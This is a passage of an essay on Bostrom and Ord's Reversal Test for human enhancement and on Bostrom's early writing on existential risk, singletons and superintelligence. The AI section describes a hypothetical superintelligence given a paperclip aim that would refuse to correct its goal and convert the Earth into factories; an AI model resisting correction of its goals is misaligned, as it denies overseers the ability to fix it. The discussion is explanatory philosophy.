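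A critic might also say that enhancing healthy people sets a precedent for further enhancement, whereas repairing damage does not. Bostrom and Ord answer by repeating the story as a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. They ask at which point it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or to prevent the recovery. This is a good reply, but it shows only that each step looks acceptable by itself, and a critic might still object to where the steps lead.

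By 2016 Nordmann and Christian Weidemann had both criticised the extended test, Weidemann in a 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics, but Clarke knew of no philosopher who had applied it in published work. That may be because the test is complicated, but it is the better of the two arguments, since it doesn't depend on how rare local optima are.

### Where the status quo survives

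Neither test favours every change. Suppose everybody could be made four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and there is no obvious benefit in everyone being taller, so the transition costs are reason enough to decline. The extended test leads to the same conclusion. If a treatment had prevented a fall in average height and the cause of the fall then disappeared, people might reasonably stop the treatment to stay the same height.

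A more realistic case involves inequality. If only rich people could afford enhancement, one might oppose it for the sake of equality. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would then be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. People who say no have to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is ideal. Bostrom and Ord note an exception for somebody whose welfare is exactly average, since a change in either direction would increase inequality. That person's present welfare is a local optimum for equality, which gives a critic a reason to oppose both changes.

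Critics can also pass the test by favoring a change in the opposite direction. Sandel, who wants parents to remain open to what they did not choose, seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome a reduction in that influence. Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass. Passing would show that his view is consistent, but not that he is right about parents.

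The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, came close to applying the test to its own position. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), it listed many worries about much longer lives, then asked whether people had already extended their lives too far. It replied that it "would not favor rolling back the average lifespan even if it were doable." The Council also denied that the present average was ideal, but it did not explain how these views fit together. It left the question after noting that life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum lifespan had hardly changed. Bostrom and Ord point out that the same question applies to the maximum. If both a shorter and a longer maximum would be worse, the Council needed to explain why. I think this is the clearest case in the paper where the test reveals a real gap in an opponent's argument.

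### Is it irrational to favour what exists?

The philosopher Jacob Nebel thought that some critics could partly meet the burden the Reversal Test places on them. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), he argues that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He relies on the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value.

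Nebel's example is the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Nobody thinks the new children make up for the old ones, and they would not even if they were slightly better children. The reason to resist a change like this is that it would destroy something valuable that already exists. Being the status quo is not in itself a reason to keep something. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right at no cost, and accepts that many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is customary.

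This explains how someone could sensibly oppose both a rise and a fall in intelligence without claiming that the present level is the best possible. Either change might damage existing ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for enhancement may still outweigh the reason to preserve what we have.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, had already argued that Cohen's principle cannot support a sweeping objection to enhancement. Cohen held that justice always overrides the principle. He also wanted All Souls College in Oxford to keep its identity, though not to stay exactly as it is, and the college has added plumbing and electricity without losing that identity. In the same way, people could change while keeping what is valuable about them. Some enhancements, such as a treatment that prevented the normal loss of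 memory and hearing in old age, would even preserve existing value.

The reason to preserve what exists also seems stronger in Job's case than in the case of enhancement, because Job's children died, whereas a woman whose memory improves is still there. In the example of the poisoned water supply, people have a way of life that suits their present intelligence, and the disappearance of the poison will disturb it. If they would still let the poison disappear, they must think the reason to preserve that way of life is fairly weak. Nebel is right that favouring what exists need not be a mistake, but this probably changes the verdict on enhancement only where the benefits are small.

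### Who has to justify what

Clarke accepts that the test has some use, but argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify it and clarify the burden of proof it creates. He also thinks they overlook a way critics can meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. Bostrom and Ord do make both weaker and stronger claims about the burden. Under their rule, a critic's lack of an explanation is only a reason to suspect bias. Later they infer that if people change their minds after applying the test, their earlier judgment was biased. That doesn't follow, because the test also presents a new argument, which can change the minds of people who weren't biased.

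Others think the burden of proof belongs on those who propose enhancement. Nordmann compared reversing that burden to creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. Clarke replies that the comparison fails because creationists ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, while there is no similar body of evidence against enhancement. *Limits to human enhancement* argues more reasonably that those who propose a change as an improvement should show that it makes life better. Bostrom and Ord can largely accept this, since they offer positive reasons for enhancement, such as cures for disease, and their test only prevents critics from treating the present level as good by default. In practice, both sides should have to give reasons.

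The Reversal Test is one-sided in another way, because it challenges only people who reject change in both directions and so cannot detect a bias in favour of the new. An enthusiast who welcomes every increase in intelligence, however large, passes automatically. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their opponents could accuse them of this bias. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, calls it "progress bias", argues that it may be as strong as status quo bias, and proposes a separate test for it.

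## Bostrom's writing on existential risk up to 2006

The institute's other large subject was how humanity's future could go permanently wrong, and Bostrom had worked out most of his ideas about it before 2005. In the central definition, from his *Existential Risks* (2002), an existential risk is one that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential.

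### Where the line falls

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and classed those that are both global and terminal as existential. Having a car stolen, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal.

The term "global catastrophic risk" is looser, and Bostrom's use of it varied. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), his article for the World Economic Forum's annual, used it for risks that could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people but fall far short of ending the species. In a talk that year at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, he seems to have counted existential risks as the worst kind of global catastrophic risk, according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Most global catastrophic risks in this wider sense are not existential.

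A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could recover. It would be existential if civilisation collapsed and they could never rebuild it, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Bostrom called even the Black Death and the world wars "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." That description is fair only if humanity has a long future, because he was comparing these events with everything that might ever happen to humanity.

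For Bostrom, whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether the loss is permanent, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to that. A world tyranny could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if the population never fell. He classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. The same empire would be an existential catastrophe if surveillance or mind control let it prevent rebellion for ever.

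The tyranny also raises the question of what humanity's "potential" is. Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds, using "posthuman" as a label for the flourishing that civilisation might one day reach:

- Bangs are fairly sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that cause extinction.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently prevent a posthuman future.
- Shrieks lead to a posthuman future that is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
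- Whimpers happen when a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what we value.

If humanity freely and contentedly gave up enhancement permanently, the result would probably count as a crunch. Leon Kass, who defended human limits, might have called it a success. A bioconservative could accept Bostrom's definition of existential risk but disagree about what humanity's potential is, whereas Bostrom's four kinds of risk assume a transhumanist view of that potential.

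Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he gave no date by which it might happen. In 2006 he cited this alongside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction within five centuries and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that present civilisation would survive the century. These estimates concern different events over different periods, so their rough agreement means little. Bostrom admitted in his talk that all the numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But he argued that even a 1% risk would deserve serious attention, given how much is at stake.

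### The cost of delay

How much is at stake is the subject of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It is addressed mainly to utilitarians, who think we should bring about as much well-being as possible. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An advanced civilisation could settle our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and support a vast population there.
2. Those people's lives would be worth living.
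3. A good life adds the same value however many other people there are and however far in the future it is lived.
4. Delaying settlement therefore wastes an enormous amount of possible well-being.
5. An existential catastrophe would waste nearly all of it.
6. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could realistically hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades.
7. So even a slight cut in existential risk is worth more than an earlier start.

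To estimate the loss in the fourth step, Bostrom assumed 10¹³ stars, each of which could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then lose about 10³⁸ lives, which he rounded to 10²⁹ per second (the calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁸). For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he also made an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is then still more than ten trillion lives per second.

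Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of rapid technological progress, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, one per cent of its value is 10 million years' worth. A century's delay would lose only a ten-millionth of the total.

This comparison depends heavily on the third premise. If we discounted future well-being by 1% a year, a year's delay would lose about 1% of the future's value, roughly as much as one percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom noted that the waste could still be enormous with some discounting, but discounting much more easily undermines the priority of safety over speed. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting for moral goods, so this is mainly a problem for readers who aren't utilitarians.

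The main objection is that nearly all the people in these sums may never exist, and nobody is harmed by not being born. On a person-affecting view, which also came up in the debate about enhancement, extinction is bad only for people who have lived or are alive when it happens. Bostrom first replied that sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people alive. He thought this loss made existential risk a very important concern, comparable to poverty or disease, but not one that overrides everything else.

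He then argued that some people now alive might live to enjoy the settled universe if medical advances halted ageing. Given how often technological forecasts fail, he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. If much longer lives and greater mental powers kept adding to a person's well-being without diminishing returns, even that small chance would be worth an astronomical amount. But people alive now would have to survive until then, so someone with this view would need to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, and could not give safety absolute priority over speed.

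It also relies on a small chance of an enormous benefit, which many people will distrust. The first part of the reply is stronger. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million of six billion people in expectation, which justifies a large effort whatever one thinks about people who may never exist.

### Survival as evidence

The best-known technical result on catastrophic risk from the institute's first months is in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), an extended version of a short piece in *Nature*. In it, Bostrom and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how often natural events destroy or permanently sterilise planets. Some physicists had worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might set off such a catastrophe, for example by creating a small black hole.

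Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this does not by itself show that these events are rare, because nobody can observe their own planet after its destruction. Even if most planets were destroyed early, the only observers would be on those that survived, and all of them would see a long history of survival. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for observers to exist limit what they can observe.

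One way around the problem is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. The other planets in our solar system have not collapsed into black holes in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence does not help with estimating the risk of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. We could not see it coming, because it would reach us at the same time as the light from the first objects it destroyed.

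For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the decay destroyed regions of space at a constant average rate of once every *τ* years, the chance that a region survived for a time *t* would be *e*^(−*t*/*τ*). With a *τ* of one billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 5.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and the Earth's late formation would be very unusual. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and ruled out a *τ* below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and one below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. This gave their headline bound of at most one such catastrophe per billion years.

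In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent argued that the first version contained a serious error. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it exists, so frequent asteroid strikes would not make late-forming planets rarer among the survivors. The method works only for catastrophes that would also destroy the region where a planet would later form, as vacuum decay would. The extended version relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, and Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes.

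The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered germs or nanotechnology weapons. These become possible only once a species has developed certain technologies, so we cannot infer from the ages of planets and stars how often they end in disaster. Accelerators are an exception, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that natural collisions would cause a disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the accelerator risk at no more than 10⁻¹² a year. Kent replied that the report's most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only ten.

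He also disputed that one chance in a trillion is "reassuringly small" when all future generations are at stake. The reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" gives him some support. A billion years of settlement by biological humans would contain about 10³⁰ lives, so a one-in-a-trillion risk each year would mean an expected loss of 10¹⁸ lives for every year of experiments. Yet by the same reasoning, a year's risk is only as bad as delaying settlement by nine hours, and a utilitarian could accept it if the physics brought settlement forward by a day.

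A month after the *Nature* piece, Bostrom wrote in the World Economic Forum's annual publication that natural hazards were unlikely to end humanity within a century, because the species had survived them for so long. He and Tegmark had just warned against this kind of inference. "Existential Risks" had been more careful, acknowledging that a selection effect might be at work. The bound in the *Nature* piece means the conclusion is still plausible for disasters that would sterilise the planet, but it does not cover lesser disasters that would kill only humans.

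### A single authority

If the gravest dangers come from human activity, reducing them may require countries to cooperate. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to follow and enforce.

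These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, each state may prefer that everyone stop, but none can safely stop alone. A singleton could end the race. It could also prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, or stop competition from gradually eliminating people who spend time on valuable but unproductive things.

A bad singleton would be dangerous because it would have no rivals. A badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their successes or be invaded, but none of this could happen to a singleton. Bostrom thought new security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. He thought a singleton was more likely than not to emerge eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international bodies. That trend is weak evidence, since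 many empires have also broken up.

### Artificial intelligence in 2006

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) was reprinted in 2006. It concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argued that such a system need not have human motives. Its designers might mistakenly give it the sole aim of making paperclips, and it could then turn the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. It would not choose to correct the mistake, because changing its aim would lead to fewer paperclips. By the same logic, a system whose main aim was to be friendly to people would try to stay friendly, so its initial aim is crucial.

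Bostrom still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, though "with great care", because it could help with other dangers, notably nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. In an invented example, a 10% risk from nanotechnology followed by a 20% risk from superintelligence gives a total risk of 28%. If superintelligence came first and removed the danger from nanotechnology, the total would be only 20%. But if the extra time on the slower route let researchers halve the risk from superintelligence, that route's total would fall to 19%. The case for haste therefore depends on how much researchers could learn by waiting, which Bostrom did not estimate.

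In Bostrom's other writing, AI was one danger among several. "Existential Risks" lists eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Even at the Singularity Summit, Bostrom spoke mainly about existential risk in general, and mentioned research on friendly AI as one possible measure alongside disease surveillance, asteroid tracking and nanotechnology safety. The introduction to *Existential Risk (Interview)*, a conversation with Bostrom in the philosophy journal *Collapse*, also lists "nonhuman intelligences" alongside natural catastrophes and biotechnology.

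AI was a small part of the institute's work in 2006, and none of the researchers who joined that year came to study it. Sandberg recalls that it was among the risks that most worried the members, but not yet a core part of their academic research. The institute's main early work on catastrophe, a conference and the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came in 2008 and treated AI as one topic among many. AI became a core part of the research after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk whose chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

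### Would cleverer people be safer?

A short passage of "The Reversal Test" connects the two main subjects of 2006, human enhancement and existential risk. Bostrom and Ord write that cognitive enhancement may create new risks but "may also help to reduce many serious threats to humanity". Cleverer people might protect themselves better against pandemics and foresee dangers that nobody yet understands. Reducing overall risk might therefore be a strong reason to develop enhancement quickly. A footnote cites "Existential Risks", where Bostrom had already recommended vigorously pursuing intelligence enhancement because it could help against a broad range of threats.

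An obvious worry is that cleverer people would also invent worse weapons. "Existential Risks" gives this worry a good deal of support, since the gravest dangers it lists are products of advanced technology. Dangerous inventions can also be accidental. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build a destructive self-copying nanomachine than a defence against it. If attack is easier than defence, making everyone cleverer by the same amount could increase the danger.

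Bostrom had proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This principle is hard to apply to enhancing intelligence, which helps people develop both. To reduce the risk, enhancement would have to improve foresight and cooperation more than it improved weapons, or arrive early enough for people to prepare for weapons that were coming anyway. Neither is certain. Even a more intelligent population might care too little about the largest disasters because of scope neglect, a bias Bostrom described in his 2006 talk. In one experiment, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000.

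A critic could pass the Reversal Test by claiming that a slightly less intelligent humanity would be safer. Bostrom would probably answer that a species not intelligent enough to develop advanced technology has already lost its potential, which is an existential catastrophe by his definition. That answer works against a large reduction in intelligence, but a small one might only slow technology down, and "Astronomical Waste" implies that delay matters little compared with existential risk. Bostrom and Ord's claim that enhancement might reduce overall risk is reasonable, but they did not show that it would.
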